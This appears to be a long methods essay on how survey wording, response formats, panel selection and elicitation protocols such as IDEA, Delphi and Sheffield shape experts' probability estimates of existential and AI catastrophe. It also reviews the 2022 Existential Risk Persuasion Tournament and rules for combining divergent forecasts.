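In November 2025 the institute misreported the answers to an earlier LEAP question about similar scenarios. It announced that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030, with AI writing prize-worthy novels and developing new cures for cancer. Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, pointed out that the experts had estimated shares of the panel, not probabilities. The organisers had asked, "At the end of 2030, what percent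 of LEAP panelists will choose" slow, moderate or rapid progress as the best description of what had happened. An expert who predicts that 30% will choose the slow scenario gives the same answer whether they are 51% or 99% sure of that prediction. Bouchard compares this with an election, where predicting that a candidate will win 55% of the vote is different from giving them a 55% chance of winning.

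An invented example shows how far the two numbers can differ. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 20% chance. If it happens, the expert expects 80% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario, and if it doesn't, 25% of the panel to choose it anyway. The expected share is

0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 36%

LEAP graded these answers by squared error, which rewards people for giving the expected share. The expert's best answer was therefore 36%, although the expert's probability of rapid progress was 20%.

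The institute worded the question indirectly because people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, in which case a direct question would have no agreed answer. Anyone can count the panel's votes and reward those who predicted them well. Bouchard objected that the method made no sense even for a clear event, but this is wrong if forecasts are scored by squared error. Bouchard's example asks what percentage of volcanologists in 2050 will say that the Icelandic volcano Eyjafjallajökull has erupted. Someone who gives an eruption a 51% chance should apparently answer 100%, because nearly all of them will agree. Under squared error, however, the best answer is again the expected share, 51%. Predicting a vote therefore reveals a probability when the voters are certain to agree on the truth, but LEAP's panelists were unlikely to agree, since some already believed that the slow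 scenario had happened and others considered it ambitious for 2030.

By 2 December 2025 the institute had corrected the report, which now stated that the average expert expected 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. The correction could not show which question people had answered. The full question, with its scenario descriptions, ran to three and a half pages, and one superforecaster admitted giving a probability instead of a share. With little extra effort, the organisers could have asked each judge for both a probability and a share, then reported the judges' own probabilities and used the predictions about the panel for scoring.

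### Similar questions with different answers

Judges can read a question correctly and still give a very different answer to another version of it. Katja Grace and colleagues found several examples when they surveyed AI researchers in 2023. They asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others when machines would be able to take over every occupation. Bouchard recounts that the median dates were 69 years apart. One of the LEAP report's authors replied that an occupation may not be the same as a set of tasks. That distinction is fair, but it seems too small to account for 69 years.

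Grace and colleagues also asked two versions of a question about human extinction or an equally permanent and severe loss of power. The median answer was 5% when the stated cause was future advances in AI, and 10% when it was humanity's inability to control advanced AI. The second event is a special case of the first, so it can't be more likely. Different people answered the two versions, so no one had to reconcile the two answers. The survey is now old, but this result is still a reason for caution when comparing answers to differently worded questions.

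### One in 20 or one in 15 million

The Forecasting Research Institute found a far larger effect in a public survey that accompanied its 2022 tournament. It asked 912 college graduates to give the probability of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage. Their median answer was 5%, compared with 1% for the tournament's superforecasters and 6% for its experts. The graduates' median for extinction caused by AI was 2%.

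The researchers later went back to the same group with a different form. It began with ten examples of known probabilities, including

- 1 in 2 that a coin lands on tails
- 1 in 300,000 that a person dies from lightning at some point in life
- 1 in 10 million that a random newborn becomes president of the United States.

Respondents then filled in the X in a "1 in X" chance of each catastrophe.

| Event by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as "1 in X" after the examples | Factor between them |
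|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from any cause | 5%, or 1 in 20 | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Extinction caused by AI | 2%, or 1 in 50 | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

At least one column must be wrong by several orders of magnitude, as titotal points out, and both might be. The second figure for total extinction is more than a thousand times lower than the tightest upper bound on natural extinction risk over the same period. The true natural risk could be that low, but to justify the figure, respondents would also have to be almost certain that humanity will not destroy itself.

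The ratio between the estimates for AI and for all causes changed much less than the estimates themselves. The median for AI was 40% of the median for all causes in the first survey and 50% in the second. People may have had a fairly stable idea of how much of the danger comes from AI, but not of how to express the danger as a number.

### What could explain the drop

The second form used odds instead of percentages, added examples, and was shown to people after they had already answered once. The experiment therefore can't show how much each change contributed.

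Titotal's preferred explanation is anchoring, in which people who are unsure of an answer shift it towards a number they have just seen. In a well-known experiment, people gave higher estimates of the number of African countries in the United Nations after watching a wheel of fortune stop at a high number. The lightning and presidency examples could have had the same effect here. Titotal adds that the words "1 in" may suggest lotteries even without examples, and that percentages can anchor people towards higher probabilities because everyday percentages nearly always lie between 1 and 100.

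Some respondents seem to have picked their answers from the examples. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the institute repeated the survey without the lowest probabilities on the list, and several people chose the lowest number that remained. They may have meant only that the event was as unlikely as anything on the list. If many people respond like this, the organisers largely determine the result when they choose the lowest example.

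The percentage scale could explain part of the effect. One in 15 million is 0.0000067%, which few people would think of writing. Someone who considers extinction very unlikely but doesn't want to answer zero will often put 1%, the next whole number. The format may also change how large a risk seems. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (Schneider, Kerr and colleagues, 2023), a review of research on presenting numbers, reports that "5%" generally seems less risky to readers than "1 in 20". A respondent who picks a number to match a feeling would then give a higher probability as a percentage than as "1 in X". That fits the direction of the drop but probably explains little of the 750,000-fold difference.

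A more basic explanation is that most people have no feeling for small probabilities in any format. Karger suspects that many can't tell 2% from 1 in 300,000, because so few events in daily life are that rare. On this view, the examples gave people a scale on which to form a belief rather than distorting one they already held, and the second answers might be better than the first.

A reader of the results proposed an experiment that would separate some of these causes. One group would see the rare events as percentages, with 0.0003% for lightning and 0.00001% for the presidency. Another would see odds, but only for fairly common events, such as 1 in 6 for a die roll or 1 in 100 for dying in a car accident. If the first group still gave tiny answers, the examples would be responsible. If the second group did, the cause would be the "1 in X" format. Adding a few risks with known probabilities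 to both versions would also show whether either format made people more accurate.

### Whether experts would shift as much

The result would matter less if it applied only to people who had never thought about extinction. An employee of the institute, writing in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect in the tournament itself, because most of its experts already held considered views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. The employee also said the size of the effect had surprised the team.

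A critic agreed about the direction but thought that this still allowed far too large a change in the estimates. The new form had lowered the public's answers by a factor of 750,000. If it lowered the superforecasters' answers by a factor of only 1,000 and the experts' by 10,000, the superforecasters' 1% would become 1 in 100,000 and the experts' 6% about 1 in 170,000. Advocates of AI safety often cite experts' percentages as a reason to take the risk seriously, and the critic wondered whether they would be citing odds of 1 in 50,000 if the surveys had used another format.

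When Karger spoke to Rodriguez and Harris in 2024, the institute had not yet tried the second form on either group. Knowing the subject doesn't by itself give people a common scale. In another survey that titotal describes, AI experts' estimates of the probability of extinction within five years ranged from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10. Some of that spread must reflect real disagreement about AI, but some experts may have written a very small number to mean "no".

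Bouchard cited the experiment as proof that wording can distort any survey. In reply, a LEAP report co-author argued that it shows only that very low probabilities are especially hard to measure. This seems right for questions such as the chance of a smaller AI disaster by 2050. The experts' median there was 62%, so a change of format could not double it, and halving it would mean a drop to 31%. But the argument gives no reason to trust the 0.08% in the slow scenario.

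### Why ignorance leads to answers of 1% to 5%

People often don't know an event's exact probability but are still right to consider it tiny. Titotal's example is the chance that Vladimir Putin will slip on a banana peel and die next year. Titotal attributes some high answers to "humility bias", the belief that anyone who knows little about an event should not call it very unlikely. The imaginary friend who gave Yellowstone a 5% chance of erupting held this belief.

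Specialists can reason in the same way as the friend. Titotal quotes a forum post whose author thought it overconfident to put the chance of malicious use of asteroid-steering technology this century below 1 in 10,000. Titotal replies that hardly anyone wants to kill billions of people, that a plotter would need dozens or hundreds of helpers, and that aiming an asteroid at Earth is much harder than making it miss. Each reason lowers the probability, and together they could easily take it below 1 in 10,000.

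There is a better argument for higher answers, which is that a judge's reasoning may be wrong. Let p be the probability that the reasoning leads to, e the chance that the reasoning contains a serious mistake, and q the probability of the event if it does. The judge's overall probability should be

(1 − e) × p + e × q

If p is one in a million, e is 5% and q is 10%, the overall probability is 0.5%, five thousand times higher than p. The possibility of a mistake accounts for almost all of it. But the result depends on q, which people seldom state. If q were 0.1%, the overall probability would be about 1 in 20,000. A mistake in an argument that something is safe does not make disaster likely, so a judge who raises an answer to 5% out of caution should be able to explain why q is so high.

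Drawing attention to an event may also raise the probability people give it. Morris cites research by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, according to which people mostly ignore very unlikely events but give them too much weight once asked to consider them. Organisers can't avoid this, since asking for a probability draws attention to the event. The social setting may matter too. When Lina Khan was asked about AI and extinction on a *New York Times* podcast, she said she had to be an optimist, then gave a probability of 15%.

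These errors all push small probabilities upwards, and that direction matters to the policy argument. Some advocates of the precautionary principle hold that if forecasters can't distinguish 0.001% from 0.000001%, governments should treat the lower figure as if it were the higher one. Stan Pinsent, another reader of Morris's post, objected that people are much more likely to say 0.001% when they mean 0.000001% than the reverse. If so, anyone who rounds small answers up for safety is correcting them in the wrong direction. The public survey suggests that people who pick the last item on a list may be an exception, giving numbers far lower than they would defend.

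### Formats for very small probabilities

Organisers have several alternatives to a blank space followed by a percentage sign.

| Way of asking | What the judge does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Common denominator | Gives every risk as a number of cases in, say, 10 million | Large numbers of cases can make a risk feel greater |
| Logarithmic scale | Marks a line on which each step is ten times less likely than the last | The ends and the middle can act as anchors |
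| Ladder of known risks | Places the event among others with known probabilities | Some people choose the lowest rung |
| Paired comparisons | Says which of two events is more likely | Takes several questions, and the judge must have a feeling for both events |
| Two formats | Answers in percentages and in odds, then explains any mismatch | The first answer can influence the second |
| Fixed probability | Names the date by which the risk reaches, say, 1% | Unsuitable if the judge thinks it never will |

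Schneider and colleagues advise against comparing odds with different denominators. Readers may think 1 in 700 is a larger risk than 1 in 500 because 700 is the larger number. A common denominator prevents this mistake, and frequencies also avoid the decimals that percentages need below 1%. But people find 10 in 200 more worrying than 1 in 20, so a denominator of 10 million, which turns 1% into 100,000 cases, might frighten some judges into lower answers. This research is weaker evidence about people who have to supply probabilities, because it mostly concerns people who read them.

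A logarithmic scale gives small probabilities as much room as large ones. Probabilities below 1% take up a hundredth of the line on an ordinary scale from 0 to 100%, but seven ninths of it on a logarithmic scale from certainty down to one in a billion. However, judges who have no idea what the probability is may mark the middle, which is 50% on the ordinary scale and about 1 in 30,000 on the logarithmic one. Pinsent suggested a version without a line, in which judges first choose a range, such as between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, and then narrow it down.

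Rodriguez and Harris's interview includes a small demonstration of the ladder. Karger asked Rodriguez for the chance that a person in the United States dies of a bee or wasp sting. She had to check whether he meant over a lifetime, then guessed less than one in a million. Karger then told her that the figure for lightning is about 1 in 300,000. She reasoned that allergic reactions to stings are probably more common and changed her answer to 1 in 70,000. The correct figure is about 1 in 50,000. Karger acknowledged that this is only one case. A sting also resembles a lightning strike much more closely than human extinction does, so a judge has less reason to place extinction above or below any particular rung.

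Paired comparisons require the least skill with numbers. A judge who considers extinction by AI more likely than death by lightning but less likely than death in a car accident has placed it between 1 in 300,000 and 1 in 100. The organisers can then choose a comparison near the middle of that range. A starting range from certainty to 1 in 10 million spans seven factors of ten. Each answer halves that span, so three comparisons narrow it to less than one factor of ten. An early mistake would put all later comparisons in the wrong part of the range, which is a good reason to repeat the first one at the end.

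Using two formats shows how strongly each anchor affects a particular judge, though it removes neither. Someone who gives extinction from AI a 2% chance can learn that this is 1 in 50, or 6,000 times the lifetime risk of dying from lightning. Someone who answers 1 in 30 million can learn that this is a third of the chance that a newborn becomes president. Either judge can then defend the number or change it. Pinsent proposed similar checks between related answers. If a judge gives 1% for extinction from all biological causes and 0.8% for natural pandemics, the organisers can ask whether natural pandemics make up 80% of the risk.

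In the last format in the table, the organisers choose the probability and the judge gives a quantity or a date. *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts* (Zhu, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) compared this format with ordinary probability questions. Over a series of surveys, 1,147 people made forecasts on a range of topics and answered some of the same questions in both formats. Their answers were more reliable when the probability was fixed. The study is one of the few direct comparisons available, but its questions were about ordinary quantities, so the result may not extend to estimates of the date by which extinction becomes 1% likely.

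### Testing the formats

The Forecasting Research Institute promised work on this problem in 2023. Morris describes plans to test whether top forecasters' judgements of tiny probabilities contradict one another, and whether they are accurate in simulated worlds where the researchers know the true probability. The institute was also trying out comparisons with known risks such as lightning. A year later, Karger told Rodriguez and Harris about a large experiment led by Pavel Atanasov. Some ways of asking had produced more accurate forecasts of unlikely events than others, but only a few hundred people had taken part by then, and Karger did not know whether the finding would hold up. In November 2025 a LEAP report author wrote that the panel now included tests of wording and format, and that more about the results would follow.

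Such tests depend on rare events with known probabilities. Researchers can ask one group for the chance of death by lightning or by a falling refrigerator as a percentage, ask another for it as odds, and see which comes closer to the recorded rate. Karger admits that extinction differs from these cases because it has no recorded rate, and suggests working towards it through intermediate questions. One example is the chance that lightning will kill a random person fifty years from now, which can be estimated from today's rate but also depends on how technology changes. Success on such questions would be better evidence than success on lightning deaths today, though they are still quite different from a judgement about AI in 2100.

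An organiser who doesn't know which format works best can split the panel at random, use a different format with each half, and publish both medians. A twofold difference between the medians would be small compared with the usual disagreement among judges. If they differed by a factor of a thousand, a modeller would have good reason not to use either median alone as an input.

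## Choosing people and running a panel

Two groups can answer nearly the same question and differ by a factor of ten. In a 2023 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, AI researchers gave a median probability of 5% that future advances in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power. In March 2026, an audience at Harvard University answered a close copy of that question before a public talk and gave a median of about 50%.

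### Specialists or superforecasters

A modeller wants judges who understand the hazard and can turn what they know into sound probabilities, but few people have shown they can do both. Specialists know how a pathogen spreads or how an AI system learns, but most have never had their forecasts scored. Superforecasters have scored well, though mainly on short-run questions. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the choice depends partly on how fast the subject is changing. If AI is developing so quickly that only people at the frontier can follow it, the superforecasters' record in slower-moving fields is less relevant.

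Someone who trains language models may know no more than other educated people about wars, weapons or emergency government, yet most accounts of extinction by AI involve some of these. If organisers have broken the risk into steps, they can ask AI researchers whether a dangerous system will exist by 2050, and security specialists whether governments could contain it. If the question can't be divided, they can recruit both kinds of specialist and publish a separate median for each group.

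### How selection changes the answer

The people most worried about a risk may also be the most likely to answer surveys about it. Suppose a field has 1,000 specialists, of whom 200 put a risk at 10% and 800 put it at 1%, so the median is 1%. If half of the worried specialists reply to a survey but only a tenth of the others do, the organisers receive 100 answers of 10% and 80 answers of 1%, and the median of the replies is 10%. Sending the survey to ten times as many people would not help if each group's response rate stayed the same.

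The definition of an expert matters for similar reasons. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey in which many AI experts were highly skilled in machine learning but had little exposure to the basic ideas of AI safety. Those least familiar with these ideas were also the least concerned. Studying the arguments may persuade people, or people who are already worried may be more likely to study them. Either way, a panel of AI safety researchers will give higher estimates than a panel of machine-learning researchers.

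*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the Harvard survey of people who heard the arguments at an evening event on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Nate Soares, who co-wrote the book, spoke for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments collected beforehand, and the audience asked questions for another 13. About 180 people attended, and 89 completed matching surveys before and after.

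Their median rose from 50% to 70%. That overstates the change, because people chose among seven ranges and the two medians are the midpoints of neighbouring ranges. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 people gave the same answer both times. The changes depended on how much people had already heard about the subject:

| Familiarity before the event | People | Raised their answer | Lowered it | Mean change (percentage points) |
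|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own description | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The bottom row depends on two people, so it is weak evidence that experts became less worried (p = 0.25). The evidence that newcomers changed their answers the most is much stronger. They also gained the most confidence in their answers, after about an hour with one advocate and a moderator. An organiser who briefs a panel could easily have the same effect unintentionally, so organisers should collect private answers before and after the briefing.

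Self-selection probably explains much of the gap between this audience and Grace's researchers. Before the talk, 93% of the matched respondents agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. But other things differed too, since the Harvard question told people to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, and AI had advanced a great deal since 2023.

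Organisers can't remove selection effects, but they can show readers who was selected and how. Grace and colleagues began with a defined list of people who had published computer science research, so readers can compare those who answered with those who did not. Readers can't make this comparison for a panel recruited through friends and mailing lists. At the least, organisers can report how many people they invited, how many refused or dropped out, and what the participants believed at the start.

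### The IDEA protocol

Once the judges have agreed to take part, the organisers must decide how far to let them influence one another. The IDEA protocol allows discussion but keeps the estimates private. Its name stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate:

1. Each judge studies the question and the background material, then privately gives an answer with reasons.
2. A facilitator shows the group all the answers without names, and the judges compare their evidence and their readings of the question. They do not have to agree.
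3. Each judge privately gives a second answer.
4. The organisers combine the second answers, usually by averaging them.

To estimate a quantity, each judge gives the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value and a best guess, in that order, then states how confident they are that the range contains the true value. Asking for the extremes first makes judges think of reasons for both low and high values before settling on a best guess. Judges choose their own confidence level because many people find it hard to produce a range that is exactly 90% likely to contain the true value.

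Hellman's calculation of the yearly risk of nuclear war supplies a suitable input: the chance that a crisis as severe as the Cuban one leads to the use of a nuclear weapon. Organisers could ask, "Out of 100 such crises, in how many would someone use a nuclear weapon?" (If they asked directly for the probability of a single event, they would normally leave out the confidence question, because people find it hard to say what a 70% chance that a probability lies in some range would mean.)

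Suppose four judges, A to D, give first-round best guesses of 20, 60, 5 and 25. The discussion reveals that B counted warning shots over the open sea. The facilitator explains that only attacks on an enemy count, and B's best guess falls to 30. C stays at 5, arguing that leaders in past crises have always found a way to back down. The others know this history but think luck played a larger part.

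To compare ranges with different confidence levels, the organisers stretch or shrink each one to a common level, here 80%. If L is the lowest value, H the highest, B the best guess and c the stated confidence, the new limits are

low = B − (B − L) × 80% / c

high = B + (H − B) × 80% / c

| Judge | Lowest | Highest | Best guess | Confidence | Range at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 40 | 20 | 80% | 10 to 40 |
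| B | 20 | 50 | 30 | 50% | 14 to 62 |
| C | 2 | 20 | 5 | 60% | 1 to 25 |
| D | 5 | 45 | 25 | 100% | 9 to 41 |
| Average | | | 20 | | 8.5 to 42 |

The input is therefore 0.20, with a range from 0.085 to 0.42. Multiplying 0.20 by Hellman's rate of 0.06 possible triggers a year, and by the third of those that become severe crises, gives a 0.4% chance each year of a crisis in which someone uses a nuclear weapon. The discussion cleared up a misunderstanding but left a real disagreement, as IDEA's designers intended.

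The stretching formula is crude, and it works badly near zero. If judge C had given a lowest value of 1 instead of 2, the lower limit would have been −0.3. Organisers can cut such a range off at zero, but stretching it on a logarithmic scale is better for the very small probabilities in existential risk.

### Delphi and the Sheffield method

In a Delphi study the judges never meet, and they learn one another's reasons only from the written summary between rounds. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* explains that anonymity reduces the influence of status and the pressure to conform, and that further rounds let judges correct answers based on a misread definition. In the example above, though, someone could have caught judge B's mistake only if B had mentioned warning shots in writing.

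The Sheffield method, which statisticians at the University of Sheffield developed, relies much more on conversation. A trained facilitator brings together a small group, usually fewer than ten people, and collects their private judgements. The group then discusses them and agrees on one probability distribution. The facilitator asks the judges what a rational and impartial observer would believe after hearing the discussion, so they can agree on a distribution even if their own beliefs still differ. The four judges in the example might decide that such an observer would find C's argument from past crises only partly convincing, and settle on a best value of 15.

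| | Delphi | IDEA | Sheffield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer | Median or mean of the last round | Average of the second private answers | One distribution that the group agrees on |
| Cost | Low for each judge, but takes weeks or months | Moderate: two rounds and a facilitated discussion | High: often a day or more with a trained facilitator |
| Number of judges | Can run to hundreds | Usually a small or medium group | Few |
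| Anonymity | Judges do not know who gave which answer | Answers have no names, but the judges may know one another | The judges talk face to face or on a call |
| Main herding risk | Judges drift towards the published average | A persuasive speaker influences the second answers | Judges give way to a senior or stubborn colleague |

Judges herd when they move towards the group's answer only because it is the group's answer, which makes the panel look more certain than its evidence allows. Delphi and IDEA record each judge's first and last answers, so a reader can see whether the spread narrowed and look for reasons that would justify it. In the Sheffield method, readers can't see that movement unless the organisers publish the private judgements along with the final distribution. The Sheffield method's advantage is that the group can give more weight to a better argument, whereas an average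 gives a judge with a decisive objection the same weight as everyone else.

For an existential risk model with dozens of inputs, running a full Sheffield workshop on each would cost too much. A modeller could use a cheaper method for most inputs and save the workshops for the two or three that change the result most.

### Two recent uses on AI risk

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, December 2025) uses IDEA to supply the inputs to a risk model. It breaks a risk into scenarios and describes each with four factors: how many groups attempt a certain kind of attack, how often each group tries in a year, how likely each stage of an attempt is to succeed, and how much damage a success causes. With invented numbers, 20 groups each making 5 attempts a year, with a 10% chance of success per attempt and $10 million of damage per success, would cause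 $100 million of damage a year on average.

The judges estimate these factors first for attackers who make little or no use of AI, then for attackers with an AI system that reaches a given score on a test of its abilities. If the chance of success rises from 10% to 15%, expected damage in the invented example rises to $150 million. For each factor, a judge gives a most likely value and a range. A computer then draws values at random from these ranges many times and calculates how often the damage exceeds a chosen limit.

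Murray and colleagues developed the procedure by working through cyberattacks, where they could measure harm in dollars and AI was already raising the risk. They found two obstacles that would be worse for extinction. There is little data on harm clearly caused by AI, which makes a model's output hard to check, and few people are expert in both AI and a particular hazard. Murray and colleagues expect many of the principles to carry over to biological weapons and loss of control, but do not claim that the procedure suits slow, diffuse harms such as labour market disruption.

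The late-2025 Delphi study of 272 experts was broader but less detailed. Over three rounds, the experts divided their probability for each of 24 kinds of AI risk among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. They gave separate estimates for a future in which governments and companies carry on as they are and one in which they take pragmatic precautions. They also judged who was most exposed to each risk and who was most responsible for dealing with it.

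The experts gave dangerous AI capabilities, such as skill at deception or weapons design, a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if nothing changes. They gave competition between developers a 16.6% chance. When they assumed precautions would be taken, the number of risks they rated above 10% fell from 18 to 5, but they still rated all 24 above 5%. They thought AI users and the general public were the most exposed, and developers, governments and regulators were the most responsible.

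A modeller should not combine these 24 figures as if they were independent risks, because the categories overlap. An AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons, and competition between developers could contribute to either. If 24 risks each had a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, treating them as independent would give a 71% chance of at least one. The experts may also have had different kinds of harm in mind, since the study's definition of a catastrophe covered financial and political damage as well as deaths. The figures are means, which a few very high answers can raise. The study presents them as a summary of what experts believe, and they are more useful for ranking the risks than as inputs to a model.

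### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament is the most thorough attempt so far to put specialists and superforecasters on the same panel. It ran from June to October 2022 with 89 superforecasters and 80 specialists. (Some accounts reverse these numbers, but only this split fits the published dropout rates.) The organisers had spent about six months writing definitions, including a three-page definition of an existential catastrophe caused by AI.

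The tournament had four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone. They then joined online teams made up of either superforecasters or specialists, and revised their answers. Next, the organisers merged superforecaster teams with specialist teams and asked for another revision. Finally, each merged team read the forecasts of other teams and could revise once more. Participants explained their answers at every stage, writing more than five million words in total. Everyone answered the questions on existential risk, plus a random selection from 45 shorter-run questions.

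Paying for accuracy was difficult because nobody would be alive to collect a prize for correctly predicting extinction. The organisers set money aside to reward accurate forecasts on short-run questions in 2024 and 2030. For long-run questions they used reciprocal scoring, which Karger and colleagues had proposed in 2022. Each participant predicts the median answer of a group of skilled forecasters without seeing the group's answers, and the organisers can score the prediction within days. The method works only if the group is well chosen, because someone paid to predict the views of random strangers has no reason to look for the truth.

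Some evidence supports reciprocal scoring on questions with known outcomes. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris about an experiment that divided 1,500 members of the public into three equal groups. One group gave forecasts without a reward for accuracy, one earned money for accuracy, and one earned money for predicting what superforecasters would say. The two paid groups did about equally well, and both beat the unpaid group. However, the tournament's main results on existential risk are the participants' own beliefs, which earned them no money.

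There were also cash prizes for persuasion, with teammates voting on whose comments and explanations had been most useful.

### What the two groups answered

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* gives the overall medians for 2100, and the institute's other publications give the medians for particular hazards. "Catastrophe" here refers to the institute's usual 10% threshold, not the lower one used in the Delphi study. The specialists for each hazard are the people who work on it.

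| Event by 2100 | Specialists' median | Superforecasters' median | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% | 2.2 |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% | 6 |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.13% | 5.6 |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% | 7.9 |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% | 7.4 |

The groups were furthest apart on AI in percentage points, but the ratio between their estimates was almost the same for extinction from AI as for extinction from nuclear war, so the dispute does not seem to come only from different views of AI. People who gave high figures for one hazard also tended to do so for the others. Karger thinks they may have had a general view of how fragile the world is, or may have expected one technology, such as AI, to make several hazards worse.

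The specialists' figures are easy to quote without the superforecasters' figures. For example, the introduction to the 2026 Delphi study states that forecasters in the tournament put the probability of extinction from AI at roughly 3%. That was the AI specialists' median, and the superforecasters' median was one-eighth as high.

Neither column represents a whole profession. The organisers contacted laboratories and think tanks and asked colleagues to pass on the invitation, and about 500 people applied. Karger calls the result a convenience sample. About 42% of the specialists had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, in which concern about existential risk is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. That probably raised the specialists' figures. Karger suggests that selection may also have lowered them, because the most worried specialists could have been too busy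 reducing the risks to spend months forecasting them. Three superforecasters told Karger they were declining because they did not think the risks were serious. If many others stayed away for these reasons, the gap between the two professions could be wider than the tournament found.

### Months of discussion with little movement

In the first stage, before participants saw each other's forecasts, the AI specialists' median probability of extinction from AI was 6% and the superforecasters' was 0.5%. By the end, the specialists' median had fallen to 3%, while the superforecasters had moved slightly away from the specialists, to 0.38%. The gap narrowed from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6, but the specialists' median was still eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve times.

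Even the fall from 6% to 3% may have had little to do with persuasion. About half of the specialists dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and a median can fall because people with high estimates leave. Karger doubts that the dropouts had much effect on the final figures, because those who stayed rarely changed their minds. Outside events could also have reassured the specialists during those months. On most other questions the two groups converged even less. The institute went back to a few participants in May 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. They had mostly kept their earlier views, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*.

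Karger and colleagues (2025) consider two explanations for this result. The first treats participants as ideal reasoners who apply Bayes' theorem to whatever evidence they find. The result is puzzling on this view, because such people should have changed their estimates after four months of hearing each other's best arguments. The second treats participants as people with limited time and attention who look for evidence that supports what they already think. They can do this more freely when a question will not resolve for decades, because they run little risk of an embarrassing outcome.

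The paper favours the second explanation, citing two findings. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. They also overestimated how high other people's long-run forecasts would be.

Both findings have other possible explanations. Karger points out that a flat line and an exponential curve look similar at the start, so two people could agree about the next few years and have good reasons to disagree about 2100. Someone who finds the evidence for a high risk convincing may also reasonably expect others who have seen it to be convinced. Neither finding explains why the superforecasters did not change their estimates, and they may have been looking for confirmation too.

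Several participants blamed the format. One recalled waiting more than a week for replies and forgetting the details of the question in the meantime. This participant's team consisted of about a dozen usernames, most of them anonymous. Another participant wanted to arrange calls to explore disagreements properly. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was worried about AI, thought the debate was spread too thinly over 59 questions and had not met anyone in the tournament with substantial expertise in machine learning. Many of his fellow superforecasters dismissed recent progress in AI as hype, and he found no way to make them look at it more closely.

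Karger, who read the debates as they happened, found their quality very uneven. In some exchanges, a specialist would cite Ord's figures, a superforecaster would reply that these were just one philosopher's opinion, and neither would learn anything. In better exchanges, one person pointed out a fact the other had overlooked, and the forecast changed.

The institute tested the complaint about shallow debate in its later project with 22 worried and sceptical participants. The group spent eight weeks on AI alone, with background reading, video calls and visiting experts. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median worried participant 30. Karger judged that by the end most people understood the other side's arguments, yet their estimates had hardly converged. Lack of time is unlikely to be the main reason the two sides still disagreed. But the organisers had picked people who disagreed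 strongly, and had chosen most of the sceptics because they gave very low figures in the tournament. The participants may therefore have been harder to persuade than most people.

Short-run accuracy has not settled which group to trust either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the two groups scored nearly the same on the 38 questions resolved so far. A modeller who uses the tournament should therefore run the model once with each group's median. Averaging the medians, 3% and 0.38%, would give about 1.7%, which neither median supports. The true probability could also lie outside the range between them.

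Karger would now ask fewer questions, give the debates more structure and recruit from a defined list of specialists. For a study of nuclear risk under way in 2024, the institute decided to survey about 100 experts without months of group discussion. So few people in the tournament had changed their minds that the institute expected to lose little by relying on the experts' first answers. A shorter task would also keep more of the experts until the end.

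## Combining different answers

A model usually takes one number per input, but a panel may give dozens that differ by factors of thousands. In the survey of AI experts that titotal describes, the highest probability given for extinction within five years, 1 in 10, was ten billion times the lowest, 1 in 100 billion. Among the 88 superforecasters who estimated the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 in the 2022 tournament, the highest answer was about 100 billion times the lowest, excluding answers of exactly zero.

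The spread of answers depends on the group and the date. Fifteen general specialists in existential risk differed by only a factor of 10 to 100 on the same question for 2100, but by far more for 2030. The gap between groups is also smaller for later dates. The AI experts' median was about 200 times the superforecasters' for 2030, 36 times for 2050 and 8 times for 2100.

Titotal explains part of this by comparing estimates of extinction risk with estimates of Tanzania's population. Someone who doesn't know the population still knows it is more than ten thousand and less than about a billion, which limits the error to about five factors of ten. No such limits apply to the probability of an event that has never happened. Reasoning in steps widens the range further because the errors multiply. The product of many independent errors tends towards a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms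 of the answers form a bell curve and the answers themselves can span many factors of ten.

### Three rules and five judges

Suppose five judges put a risk at 0.01%, 0.1%, 1%, 5% and 30%. The arithmetic mean of their answers is 7.2%, and the median is 1%. A third common rule, the geometric mean of odds, is to convert each probability to odds, take the geometric mean of those odds, and convert the result back to a probability, which gives about 0.74%.

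1. Convert each probability p to odds, p / (1 − p). The five answers become 0.0001, 0.0010, 0.0101, 0.0526 and 0.4286.
2. Multiply the odds together and take the fifth root, which gives 0.00744.
3. Convert this back to a probability: 0.00744 / 1.00744 = 0.74%.

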